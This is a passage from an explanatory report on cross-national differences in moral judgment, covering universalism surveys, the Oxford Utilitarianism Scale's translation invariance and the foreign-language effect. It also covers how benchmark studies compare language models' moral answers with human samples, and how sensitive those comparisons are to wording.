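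The team could also study democracy by comparing people within the same country. In a country that democratized recently, young people have spent a larger share of their lives under democracy than old people. In a country that has become less democratic, the reverse may be true. If democracy makes people more universalist, the gap in universalism between young and old should differ between these countries, and it did. People with one standard deviation more lifetime experience of democracy were, on average, 0.08 standard deviations more universalist.

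The team also compared 2,741 migrants with others living in the same country. Those born in more democratic countries gave more to domestic strangers, but not detectably more to foreigners. This is better evidence of causation than the correlations in the table, but the team calls the evidence tentative, which seems right. The effect of age groups' experience is small and not significant in the uncorrected data, and people who leave an undemocratic country may differ from those who stay.

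### How wide people draw the circle

Psychologists have studied the same question by asking who or what deserves moral concern. For *Moral expansiveness around the world*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023) surveyed 6,665 people, mostly students, at universities in 36 countries. Participants placed 30 entities, from relatives and foreigners to villains, animals and plants, on a diagram of concentric circles. An entity scored 3 in the inner circle of concern, 2 in the outer circle, 1 on the fringes and 0 outside. The average total was 46 out of a possible 90.

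Differences between countries accounted for about 4% of the variance in these totals. The size of the circle was not significantly related to a country's income or level of democracy. The money survey also found no sign of greater impartiality in rich countries overall. Within countries, people who trusted others more had somewhat wider circles. The participants in this study were students at a few dozen universities, most of them in richer countries, so it is a much weaker basis for ranking nations than Gallup's samples.

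The total also doesn't show who is inside the circle. Eighteen of the 30 entities are human. Someone who put all of these in the inner circle and everything else outside would score 54, and would be treating strangers exactly like her family. Someone who put family, friends, other members of her own group, and all the animals, plants and natural places in the inner circle would also score 54, even though she left every other human being outside and gave strangers no moral concern.

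Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at strangers more directly in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*. They used only human entities and measured the gap between a person's concern for the inner circle and for the fringes. In their first study, of 301 people in China, those who identified more with humanity as a whole tended to have a smaller gap (a correlation of −0.37). The gap depended mostly on how much people cared about those on the fringes, and much less on how much they cared about those closest to them. It seems people can become more impartial by caring more about outsiders, without caring less about their families. The $1,000 question doesn't allow for this, because giving more to the stranger means giving less to the friend.

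Zhao and colleagues connect the gap to the sociologist Fei Xiaotong's well-known description of Chinese society. Fei compared a person's relationships to the ripples from a stone thrown into a lake, with obligations weakening as the ripples spread. His description fits China's last place in the money survey. But everyone in Zhao and colleagues' study was Chinese, so the study cannot show that the pattern is stronger in China than elsewhere.

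### Sharing a windfall and giving up a kidney

Respondents give up nothing when they divide money or draw circles. Three of the five impartial beneficence items on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale are more demanding, because they are about a duty to give up a kidney, a leg or spare money. Only the item on favouring people close to oneself resembles what the economists measure.

A person could easily score high on one measure and low on the other. Someone who splits every $1,000 equally might reject all three duties, and someone who firmly believes in them might give her sister $800 of the $1,000.

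The two recipients in the money question also have the same standard of living. That is a sensible way to isolate favouritism, but it removes the usual reason for sending money abroad, greater need. A Norwegian who favours a Norwegian over an equally well-off foreigner might still think most of her charity should go to Ethiopia. The survey is therefore only indirect evidence on questions like the one about the malaria charity and the brother short of rent.

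There is much less cross-national evidence on the more demanding duties. In *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2021) gave the Oxford scale to 15,420 people from ten Latin American countries in May 2020. They recruited through the social media accounts of two science outreach projects, and 14,443 of the participants (94%) were from Argentina. Only 32 were from Panama and 37 from Honduras. The study could provide a human baseline other than the 282 online workers in the Oxford study, but its sample is mostly Argentine and cannot show how Latin American countries differ from one another.

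It does show that the two halves of utilitarianism, instrumental harm and impartial beneficence, are only weakly correlated outside the English-speaking world too. The correlation was 0.13, almost the same as the 0.14 in the Oxford study. Both scores correlated with accepting sacrifice in trolley cases, but the correlation was much stronger for instrumental harm. For a case like Footbridge, it was 0.39 for instrumental harm and 0.10 for impartial beneficence.

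The scores also predicted opinions about the pandemic. Participants judged five policies or actions, including a ban on public gatherings until there was a vaccine, and a rule giving ventilators to patients under 30 before older ones with the same chance of recovery. People who scored high on either measure tended to put public health ahead of privacy and ordinary social life. But those high in instrumental harm were more willing to favour younger patients and to let researchers cause rodents severe pain to speed up a vaccine, while those high in impartial beneficence tended to reject both. Navajas and colleagues found both patterns again in a sample of 1,300 Americans matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. A triage rule that favours younger patients could therefore appeal to one kind of "utilitarian" and offend the other.

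### Harm and impartiality side by side

People who accept more harm to save others are only slightly more likely to favour impartial aid. The link could still be stronger across countries, because the causes of differences between societies need not be the causes of differences within them. Awad and colleagues argue that people who depend on the same relatives and neighbours for life learn not to endorse sacrifice, and the economists argue that people in such societies learn to put their own group first. If both are right, people in close-knit societies should be less likely to endorse sacrifice and less likely to favour impartial aid.

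The table sets six countries' acceptance of sacrifice, averaged across Switch, Loop and Footbridge, beside their rank in the universalism survey, where 1st is the most universalist of the 60:

| Country | Acceptance of sacrifice (Awad and colleagues) | Universalism rank, corrected | Universalism rank, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Highest in the Americas | 19th | 33rd |
| Colombia | Lowest in the Americas | 8th | 22nd |
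| Czechia | Highest in Europe | 37th | 53rd |
| Vietnam | Highest of ten Asian countries | 52nd | 8th |
| Japan | Among the lowest in Asia | 49th | 46th |
| China | Lowest of ten Asian countries | 60th | 60th |

China and Japan are low on both measures, as the two theories together predict. Other countries in the table fit the theories less well. Colombians were more universalist than Americans but less willing to accept sacrifice. Czechs were the most accepting of sacrifice in Europe but below the middle on universalism. Vietnam is the most striking exception on the corrected figures, with very high acceptance and low universalism, but it is near the top of both measures on the uncorrected figures. Almost half of the Vietnamese respondents also did not answer at least one question about money, so the country's rank is doubtful in either column.

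These six cases rule out a strict rule that countries accepting more harm are always more impartial, or always less. They are too few to estimate a correlation, especially since most were included because they were extreme on the first measure. Colombia was lowest in the Americas on that measure, but it may well accept more sacrifice than China does. The two measures also sampled different people. Many of the website visitors who answered the trolley cases were young graduates, while Gallup's samples represent whole adult populations, so the two entries in Colombia's row may describe groups that think differently.

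A proper test would ask the same representative sample in each country both about sacrificing some people to save others and about helping strangers as much as their own. Until someone runs that test, a developer who knows how a country's people answer the Footbridge dilemma has little basis for guessing whether they would want a hospital to treat visitors from abroad on the same terms as local residents.

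## Can scores from different countries be compared?

Even a survey with a representative sample in every country would need translated questions, and a translated question may be easier or harder to agree with than the original. One country could then score higher than another because of the wording, even if people in both countries think alike. Psychologists have tested the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale for this problem, and the results rule out most comparisons of national averages on it. Findings based on comparing answers within each country are much safer.

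### How the same attitude can produce different scores

Measurement invariance is the property that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups, which makes their scores comparable. Researchers usually test for it with a simple model of how a person answers an item:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude is what the researchers want to measure, such as how strongly someone favours impartial beneficence. They can't observe it directly and it has no natural unit, so they typically set its average to 0 in one group and measure it in standard deviations. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is 0. The loading is how much the expected answer rises for each one-unit rise in the attitude. Error is everything else that affects the answer, such as misreading the question.

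Some items measure an attitude much better than others. In Kahane and colleagues' sample of 282 people, the item about giving up a kidney had a standardized loading of 0.74 on impartial beneficence, compared with 0.38 for the item about favouring people close to oneself.

Invariance comes in levels, each stricter than the one before. Configural invariance requires the same items to reflect the same attitudes in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. It lets researchers compare how strongly an attitude is related to something else, such as empathy, but not average scores. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which adds equal intercepts, so that people with the same attitude give the same answers on average in every group.

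Suppose the average attitude to instrumental harm is 0 in two invented countries, A and B. Three of the four items have an intercept of 3 in both countries. The fourth, about using political oppression for a short period, has an intercept of 4 in A and 3 in B, perhaps because B's translation uses a word that people associate with a former dictatorship. The average score will be (3 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3.25 in A and 3.00 in B, so A will look more willing to accept harm even though the average attitudes are identical. The difference of 0.25 is larger than the 0.16 that separated the two furthest clusters of countries in the instrumental harm scores that Bago and colleagues collected.

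Unequal loadings are harder to spot because their effect can change direction. Suppose an item has an intercept of 3 in both countries, but a loading of 1 in A and 0.5 in B. If both populations have an attitude of +1, the expected answers are 4 in A and 3.5 in B. If both have an attitude of −1, the expected answers are 2 in A and 2.5 in B, so B looks more accepting.

### One questionnaire in fifteen languages

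Bago and colleagues' experiment in 45 countries used translations of the scale that nobody had yet checked in this way. *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages* (Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2024) compares the English version with 14 translations, using the experiment's data.

For each translation except the Turkish one, which came from an earlier study, one group translated the scale and another translated it back into English. The groups then discussed any discrepancies, tested the translation on two non-academics and asked local laboratories for adjustments. Oshiro and colleagues analyzed responses only from people who answered in their native language, did not find the survey confusing and passed checks for carelessness, such as denying that they were born on February 30th. This left about 18,000 people, from 399 who answered in Greek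 to 6,325 who answered in English.

To test configural invariance, the team randomly shuffled people between the English group and each translation's group 1,000 times to see how badly the two-attitude model would fit if language made no difference. Six translations passed: French, Italian, Russian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish. All except Russian also reached metric invariance. None reached scalar invariance, which is needed to compare averages.

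Oshiro and colleagues advise against comparing scores from the other eight versions (Chinese, German, Greek, Hungarian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian and Serbian) with English ones. Some versions failed by much more than others. The Greek version showed only three significant signs of local misfit, while the Chinese, German and Polish versions each showed 21. The two-attitude model fitted the Greek answers better than the English ones, so a version can work well by itself and still differ from the original.

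Bilingual reviewers had also read every translation and flagged six items, all for grammar and all in the Hungarian and Spanish versions. The Spanish version still passed the configural test, and seven versions with no flagged items failed it. Careful reading is evidently a poor way to tell whether a translation will work like the original.

Many versions failed. The team thought of several explanations for each failure, from awkward wording to real differences in how people understand the ideas, but had no evidence for choosing between them. Some of the failed versions may actually be equivalent, because the two-attitude model fitted imperfectly in most languages, including English, and this can make equivalent versions look different.

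The scores are also noisy. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the attitude and not from error. Most reliability estimates were between 0.5 and 0.7, and none reached the customary minimum of 0.8. Random error has little effect on national means, because it largely cancels out when several hundred people are averaged, but it weakens correlations. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.3. By the same arithmetic, the correlation of 0.14 between the two halves of the original scale could reflect a true correlation of about 0.23, which is still weak.

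### How large the distortion is

A translation can fail a statistical test and still be close enough for practical purposes, so Oshiro and colleagues estimated how far differences in the items shift each version's total score relative to the English one. The Chinese total for impartial beneficence, which sums five items, shifts by 5.04 points, an average of about 1 point per item on the scale from 1 to 7. The Russian total shifts by 3.49 points, or about 0.7 per item. The totals for instrumental harm, which sum four items, shift less, by 1.06 points in Chinese (about 0.27 per item) and 0.98 in Russian (about 0.25 per item).

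The table applies the same calculation to all 14 translations. It gives the size of each shift but not its direction.

| Version | Highest level of invariance with English | Shift in impartial beneficence | Shift in instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | None | 1.01 | 0.27 |
| Russian | Configural | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Polish | None | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Turkish | Metric | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Italian | Metric | 0.24 | 0.47 |
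| Romanian | None | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Hungarian | None | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Spanish | Metric | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| German | None | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Greek | None | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Serbian | None | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| French | Metric | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Slovak | Metric | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Portuguese | None | 0.04 | 0.66 |

A one-point shift is very large, since the standard deviation among individuals is about 1.2. Smaller shifts matter too, because ten of the 14 shifts for instrumental harm exceed 0.16, the widest gap between Bago and colleagues' clusters. The wording could have created that gap or hidden a bigger one, so the clusters' similar averages are weak evidence that people in different clusters think alike.

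The sizes of the shifts match the test results only loosely. The German version failed at the first level but has small shifts, while the French version reached metric invariance but shifts instrumental harm by half a point. However, the estimates for the eight versions that failed assume they have the same structure as the English version, which they do not, so the one-point figure for Chinese is rough.

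### Versions that may be comparable

Exact equality is a demanding standard, and a questionnaire might be usable if most of its items work the same way across countries. For such cases, alignment optimization estimates the group averages that leave as few large differences as possible in how items work across groups. This is like lining up two rulers by matching most of their marks and ignoring a few misprints.

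Oshiro and colleagues applied it to English and the six translations that had passed the configural test. It flagged 13 of the 63 items in these seven versions, or 21%, within the usual limit of 25%. Six of the 13 were in the Turkish version. They concluded that researchers can validly compare ordinary scores across the French, Slovak and Spanish versions, although their results also flag the Spanish item on political oppression. For the other versions, they recommend a statistical model that allows for differences between items.

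Alignment also gives adjusted averages, which put Turkish speakers about 1.1 standard deviations above English speakers on impartial beneficence and Russian speakers about 1.6 below. Among the six translations in the table above, the shifts in impartial beneficence were largest for Russian, Turkish and Italian, in that order, and so were the estimated differences in the attitude itself. Some of the apparent fault in the items may therefore be real disagreement. Higher agreement with every item could come from a population that agrees more or from a translation that makes the items easier to agree with, and only further assumptions can separate the two explanations.

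Countries that share a language may be easier to compare. The Spanish validation study, *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* (2025), tested 3,427 people in Spain, Chile and Colombia and confirmed measurement invariance across the three samples.

Validation studies in a single language test whether the scale works in that language, not whether its scores can be compared across countries. In *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, Carron, Blanc and colleagues (2023) gave a new French translation to 552 people. The two-attitude model fitted acceptably, and reliability was 0.67 for impartial beneficence and 0.73 for instrumental harm. As in English, people high in impartial beneficence had more empathic concern, and people high in instrumental harm had more psychopathic traits. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2025) used a 2019 survey of 378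 people to validate a different German translation from the one in the 15-language study. The model's fit was slightly below the recommended level until the team allowed for extra similarity between two pairs of items, including the kidney item and the one about sacrificing a leg, which made it adequate. Reliability was 0.76 for impartial beneficence and 0.72 for instrumental harm.

These studies are good evidence that the questionnaire works in French and German, but neither tested its version against the English one. The average instrumental harm score was 3.19 in both, which does not show that the French and the Germans hold the same view, because the translations differ. Where the English scale has "morally right" to harm an innocent person, the German version has *moralisch richtig*, which means the same, but the French version has *moralement acceptable*. Calling an act acceptable is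 a weaker claim than calling it right, so the French item is probably easier to agree with.

Even the answer scale can differ. The Chinese version that Zhao and colleagues used runs from 1 to 6, so its midpoint is 3.5 instead of 4.

In a Turkish validation study that Carron and colleagues describe, impartial beneficence was associated with more psychopathy and less empathic concern, and instrumental harm with less psychopathy and more empathic concern. This is the exact reverse of the usual pattern. Carron and colleagues suggest that culture or the study's student sample may explain it. But the study is weak evidence about Turkish morality, because swapping the two scores by mistake during the analysis would produce the same result.

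### Who answers the questions

Even when a question is translated perfectly, comparing countries can mislead if different kinds of people answer it in each. Suppose that in each of two countries, 60% of young graduates and 40% of everyone else would push the man in Footbridge. If young graduates make up 80% of the first country's sample and 30% of the second's, 56% of the first sample and 46% of the second will accept pushing him. If the two populations have the same mix of people, this ten-point gap comes entirely from the sampling.

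The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part, and many were young male graduates. Where few people have internet access, visitors are likely to be even less typical of their country. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but this corrects only for traits they recorded, such as age and education, and not for whatever else made people want to take part.

Oshiro and colleagues say the laboratory network's samples are also unlikely to represent any country's population. Excluding careless and confused participants may have made the groups less alike, because it removed 45% of those who finished the Chinese version, 27% for the English version and only 12% for the German version.

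The validation studies also sampled narrow groups. Carron and colleagues' French sample was 83% women, with an average age of 22. Ambrasė and colleagues recruited through a university's mailing lists and through posters and flyers in Tübingen, and 64% of their participants were women. In the German data, women scored higher than men on impartial beneficence, so even with perfect translations, a comparison of the two samples would partly reflect their different shares of women.

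Language is also a poor proxy for culture. The Spanish-language answers in the 15-language study came from Spain and seven Latin American countries, which the analysis treated as one group. The review chapter *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) points out that when speakers of two languages differ, the cause could be the language, the culture or the place. One remedy is to recruit people who speak both languages and randomly assign which one they answer in.

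### The foreign-language effect

Experiments have found that the same people may judge a sacrifice differently in a second language, which is called the moral foreign-language effect. In one experiment the review chapter describes, half of the participants were Spanish speakers who had learned English, and half were English speakers who had learned Spanish. The effect depended on whether the language was foreign to the participant, not on whether it was Spanish or English.

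*Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 46 samples with 9,672 people, found that people favoured sacrifice more in a foreign language, by 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 in "personal" dilemmas such as Footbridge and 0.11 in "impersonal" ones such as Switch, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. In impersonal dilemmas, the effect was larger when people gave ratings (0.27) than when they chose between two answers (0.05).

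*Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) also found the effect in dilemmas like Footbridge, and found that more proficient speakers were less likely to choose the sacrifice. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, reports that proficiency affects answers to personal dilemmas but rarely to impersonal ones.

One explanation is that a foreign language weakens both the feeling that harm is wrong and the wish for the best outcome. Białek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with invented numbers in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*. In a case like Switch, both motives might have a strength of 8, and a 25% reduction leaves them equal at 6. In a case like Footbridge, the feeling that harm is wrong might start at 10 and the wish for the best outcome at 8. The same reduction leaves them at 7.5 and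 6, so the gap narrows from 2 to 1.5 and more people accept the sacrifice.

The foreign language effect may be smaller than the meta-analysis suggests. Gawronski and Ng cite a meta-analysis in which it was very small even for personal dilemmas. In *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026) found no effect on moral decisions in two preregistered studies, although participants in the first study took longer and felt less sure of their answers in the foreign language. In *Revisiting the moral foreign language effect*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no significant effect among 255 Chinese–English bilinguals who judged 14 dilemmas.

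By contrast, the effect was large in Białek and colleagues' own study of 103 native Chagga speakers in Tanzania. Participants rated a man who sacrificed one villager to save five as more moral, by 1.15 points on a ten-point scale, when they heard the story in Swahili rather than Chagga. But a single interpreter produced both versions, and nobody independently checked his accuracy. A slightly milder word in the Swahili version would also have raised the ratings, which is the problem of unequal intercepts again.

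If answering in a foreign language raises willingness to sacrifice by 0.32 standard deviations, which is a high estimate, and willingness follows a bell curve, then a group in which 40% would push the man when asked in their native language would rise to about 53% in a foreign one. If a quarter of a country's respondents answered in a second language, the national figure would rise by about three points. The Moral Machine offered ten languages to visitors from 42 countries, so some of them must have answered in a second language. Because the effect is concentrated in cases like Footbridge, it would make the drop in acceptance from Loop to Footbridge look smaller in some countries than in others. Awad and colleagues found that the size of this drop varies between countries and took the variation as a sign of cultural influence.

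### Which findings hold up

These problems probably did not produce the order of the trolley cases. The same people judged Switch, Loop and Footbridge in the same language, so an unusual sample or a general tendency to approve would tend to raise all three figures together. Even if everyone had answered in a foreign language, an increase of about 13 points for Footbridge would not close the average 30-point gap between it and Switch. Wording could explain the order only if all ten translations had skewed answers in the same direction. These problems are also unlikely to explain the effect of personal force, because Bago and colleagues randomly assigned people to the versions and found the effect with both the trolley and the speedboat.

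Interpreting correlations within a country doesn't require equal intercepts either. The two halves of utilitarianism are nearly uncorrelated in the American and Latin American samples, and also in the French (0.07) and German (0.04) ones. A translation could hide a strong correlation only by badly damaging the items, and the items within each half still correlate with one another in French and German.

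The money survey is the best evidence on differences between countries. Its samples were random, and 30% of a sum is the same share in every language, while a 5 on an agreement scale may not mean the same thing everywhere. Translation still matters, because interviewers had to explain who the two recipients were. The survey can be used to identify large differences that appear with and without the correction for reversed answers, such as China's low score, but not to determine a country's exact rank.

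Rankings of countries by average score on the Oxford scale, or by the share of website visitors who accept a sacrifice, are unreliable. If a language model is scored against these national figures, their errors carry over into its score. The correlations between relational mobility and acceptance also depend on these figures, so they need to be confirmed in representative samples. Large gaps that recur in separate studies are more trustworthy, and the clearest example is the gap between the United States and China. The evidence for Vietnam's top ranking on Footbridge is much weaker, because it comes from volunteers on a single website.

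## Is one human sample a fair standard for judging a model?

Researchers usually test whether a language model's moral views match people's by comparing its average answers with those of a single human sample. For the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, that sample has mostly been the 282 online workers from the original study. But the human average depends partly on who was sampled, and the model's average depends partly on how researchers asked the questions. A gap between the two is informative only if it is too large for these choices to explain, and only some published gaps are that large.

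### The Greatest Good Benchmark

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the scale's nine items. Models' answers often depend on how a question lists the options, so the study used six versions of the instructions. Some offered only words, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and others added numbers. Several reversed the order of the options or the meaning of the numbers. Each model answered each item ten times under each version, reasoning about the item before each answer. That made 540 answers per model, 300 on impartial beneficence and 240 on instrumental harm.

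The human averages were 3.65 for impartial beneficence and 3.31 for instrumental harm. Of the 14 models with usable scores on impartial beneficence, ten were significantly above the human average, two were below it, and two did not differ significantly. On instrumental harm, nine of the 11 models with usable scores were significantly below the human average. Marraffini and colleagues call this combination an "artificial" morality because it matches neither the human average nor any of the moral theories they considered. But it is not especially rare among people, since Kahane and colleagues counted 67 people in the sample of 282, about a quarter, who scored above the midpoint on impartial beneficence and below it on instrumental harm.

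The team averaged scores across the six versions to cancel out any tendency to pick a particular number or position. Averaging can also make a model with no view look moderate. In two of the four numbered versions, 7 means "strongly agree", and in the other two it means "strongly disagree". Across these four, a model that always picked 5, whatever the item, would average exactly 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The team discarded five of the 30 scores because the answers varied too much, but it kept others with standard deviations as high as 1.85, so this model would have passed as consistent.

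Nine items are not many, so the team had GPT-4 write 110 more and kept 90 after three experts in utilitarianism reviewed them. Nine models answered both sets. In 17 of 18 comparisons, a statistical test indicated that a model's averages on the two sets differed by less than one point. That margin is generous, since many of the gaps between models and people are smaller than one point. No human sample has answered the new items, so 3.65 and 3.31 are not baselines for them. The new items are still useful for comparing models with one another, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses them that way.

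Newer models have replaced all 15, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The 2026 studies discussed below used other questions, so they do not show whether current models have the same profile.

### The people behind the averages

The 282 people all answered in English, about 80% had attended college, and 63% were women. Marraffini and colleagues acknowledge that this sample is narrow, but note that the 15,420 Latin Americans surveyed by Navajas and colleagues had similar averages of 3.88 for impartial beneficence and 3.38 for instrumental harm. They call this strong evidence that the averages are not specific to one small community, though they do not claim that either sample represents humanity.

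The defence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Nearly all were Argentines reached through science outreach projects, so the survey adds roughly one country. These participants may also have more in common with the online workers than with most other Argentines. They completed the scale just after judging a trolley case and five dilemmas about the pandemic, which could have influenced their answers. Navajas and colleagues say they could not control how representative the sample was. Translation can also shift averages by as much as the differences between these two samples, so similar scores don't necessarily reflect similar views.

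A third sample, the 552 people who answered Carron and colleagues' French version, is further away, averaging 4.10 for impartial beneficence and 3.19 for instrumental harm. This narrow sample is a poor guide to French opinion, but it shows how much a human average can change when researchers use a different convenience sample. Some published averages also need to be converted before they can be compared. For example, a score of 4 on the six-point Chinese version used by Zhao and colleagues corresponds to 1 + (4 − 1) × 6/5 = 4.6 on the original seven-point scale, assuming that people use the two scales in the same way.

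### Swapping the baseline

The table compares three of the benchmark's models with each human average. A positive number means the model scored higher than the people did.

| Model and dimension | Score | Gap from Oxford sample | Gap from Latin American sample | Gap from French sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, impartial beneficence | 3.64 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B, impartial beneficence | 4.01 | +0.36 | +0.13 | −0.09 |
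| Gemini 1.0 Pro, impartial beneficence | 5.82 | +2.17 | +1.94 | +1.72 |
| GPT-4, instrumental harm | 2.04 | −1.27 | −1.34 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3 70B, instrumental harm | 2.02 | −1.29 | −1.36 | −1.17 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, instrumental harm | 1.65 | −1.66 | −1.73 | −1.54 |

On impartial beneficence, GPT-4 almost exactly matches the Oxford average and is closer to it than any other model. It is less impartial than the Latin American sample and clearly less impartial than the French one, ranking second closest to the Latin American average and fourth closest to the French. Llama 3 70B is more impartial than the Oxford and Latin American samples and slightly less impartial than the French. It differs from the Oxford average by 0.36, while the French average differs from it by 0.45. If a gap of 0.36 from the Oxford average put a model out of line with humanity, the French participants would be even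 further out of line.

Replacing the Oxford sample with either of the other two does not change Gemini 1.0 Pro's verdicts or any model's verdict on instrumental harm. All ten models that scored significantly above the Oxford sample on impartial beneficence also scored above the other two samples, and all nine that scored significantly below it on instrumental harm also scored below the other two. The benchmark's main finding therefore holds with any of the three samples as the baseline. But all three consist of volunteers answering in European languages, so a broader set of baselines could still contradict it.

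### Three hundred answers from one respondent

The benchmark's significance tests are harder to interpret than its averages. A *t*-test compares the gap between two averages with the random error in them, which shrinks as the number of independent observations grows. The human sample has 282 independent observations, one per person, whereas a model's 300 answers on impartial beneficence all come from one respondent.

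Marraffini and colleagues treat repeated answers as independent because the model generates each one separately. They are right in the narrow sense that no answer influences the next, so more answers give a more precise estimate of how that model responds to those five items. But the extra answers reveal very little about how it would respond to other statements about impartial beneficence. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) lists among its own limitations that repeated samples from a single model violate the independence that standard tests assume.

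A common formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* answers are spread equally over several items, with *m* answers to each, and any two answers to the same item have a correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. Here *n* is 300 and *m* is 60. If *ρ* were 0.5, an invented but plausible value, the 300 answers would be worth about ten. For Mixtral 8x7B, whose answers had a standard deviation of 1.60, the margin of error would grow from about 0.2 to about 1.0. Its average was 0.56 above the Oxford sample's, which is well outside the smaller margin and well inside the larger one.

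If a researcher cares only about these five items, the smaller margin is reasonable. Significance then depends largely on how many answers the researcher collects. If the human average were treated as exact, GPT-4's gap of 0.01 would become statistically significant after about 35,000 answers, even though it is too small to be important.

The team's test of whether wording matters has a more serious problem. The team asked GPT-3.5 about one item ten times under each wording at a temperature of 0, a setting that removes almost all randomness from a model's answers. The ten answers to each wording were therefore nearly identical and provided little more evidence than one, but the test counted them as ten separate answers. Better evidence from other studies supports the team's conclusion that wording matters.

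### The same model, asked differently

Himmelreich tested four OpenAI models on Switch and Footbridge in March 2026, using several wordings of each. When the prompt mentioned the trolley problem without describing it and included the question "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and mostly refused or gave no clear answer. When the prompt described the case in full, GPT-4o answered yes every time. Awad and colleagues found an average of 81% across 42 countries, so GPT-4o appears to accept the sacrifice much less often than people do with the first wording and more often with the second. In Footbridge, GPT-4o mini answered yes at most 7% of the time with three of the wordings, but 92% of the time when asked whether pushing the man is morally permissible.

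The results also varied by date. Nine days earlier, GPT-4o's rate for the first Switch prompt had been 30%, with the same model version and settings. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or some other part of the system around the model. Many of the missing answers were refusals, which are a poor measure of a model's judgment of how acceptable the sacrifice is.

Even the labels on the options can change a result. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated a study that compared models with the Moral Machine's human visitors. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the models' preferences often reversed. The earlier study had also distributed features such as age unevenly between the two labels, so a model that favoured one label could appear to have a moral preference. Oh and Demberg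 concluded that the earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up.

Newer models' moral judgments still depend on how a question is asked. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and a version of GPT-5.6 called Luna. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an act done for the greater good, and others asked whether it opposed the act. A consistent model would say yes to one and no to the other. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse the act when doing so required answering "yes" rather than "no". Most of this gap came from a bias against the word "yes", and the rest from a bias toward the option printed last.

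GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no difference on the same test, which only reversed the questions. A difference appeared when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order. With reasoning turned off, Luna was 42 points more likely to endorse an act when that meant agreeing with what the question proposed than when it meant disagreeing.

Huang also found formats that work better. Ratings of each option on a numerical scale stayed fairly consistent across 24 versions of the question. When models instead stated a decision in their own words and a second model classified it, these decisions agreed closely with the ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). Models' moral judgments are therefore measurable, but a single yes-or-no question is a bad way to measure them. Huang also avoids the problem of repeated answers by treating each dilemma as one observation, so the margins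 of error are based on at most 18 dilemmas, even though the study collected 1.35 million answers.

Whether a model appears to match human judgments can depend on the response format, even when the human sample stays the same. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared 11 models with four graduate students in computer science, who had rated 20 scenarios about restricting rights. None of the models differed significantly from the students in their ratings, but nine did in their open-ended answers. The agreement on ratings is weak evidence of similar views, because a comparison with four people can detect only large differences. The students gave the same rating as one another in only 21% of comparisons.

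### Models in groups

The people in the Oxford sample answered alone. Developers increasingly combine several AI agents that discuss a task before acting, and a model may answer differently in a discussion than it does alone. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* with six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model first rated a set of dilemmas alone, from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the model then discussed each dilemma over several rounds, tried to agree, and rated it again.

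In "personal" dilemmas such as Footbridge, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable when they were in groups than when they were alone. Across the models, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in groups. The effect was largest for Gemma 3, and for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas such as Switch.

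Human groups also accept more sacrifice than individuals do, so a group of AI models might match a group of people even if it doesn't match a person. But the reasons for the shift seem to differ between people and models. An earlier study used the CNI model to trace the human shift to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues applied the CNI model to AI models and found that the shift went with less sensitivity to norms in some cases and more impartiality in others. If a hospital uses several agents to draft triage rules, the group's score is the relevant one, and people answering alone are the wrong baseline.

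### Other ways to compare a model with people

We can judge models against several standards other than a single sample's average, and the choice of standard can change which model counts as closer to people. Suppose that country A has 30 million people and country B has 10 million, and that people in both rate a statement in favour of instrumental harm from 1 to 7. In A, 80% answer 2 and 20% answer 6. In B, 20% answer 2 and 80% answer 6. The national averages are 2.8 and 5.2. Model X answers 3 in 60% of conversations and 4 in the rest, while Model Y always answers 2.

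A population-weighted mean multiplies each country's average μ by its share *w* of the total population and adds the results:

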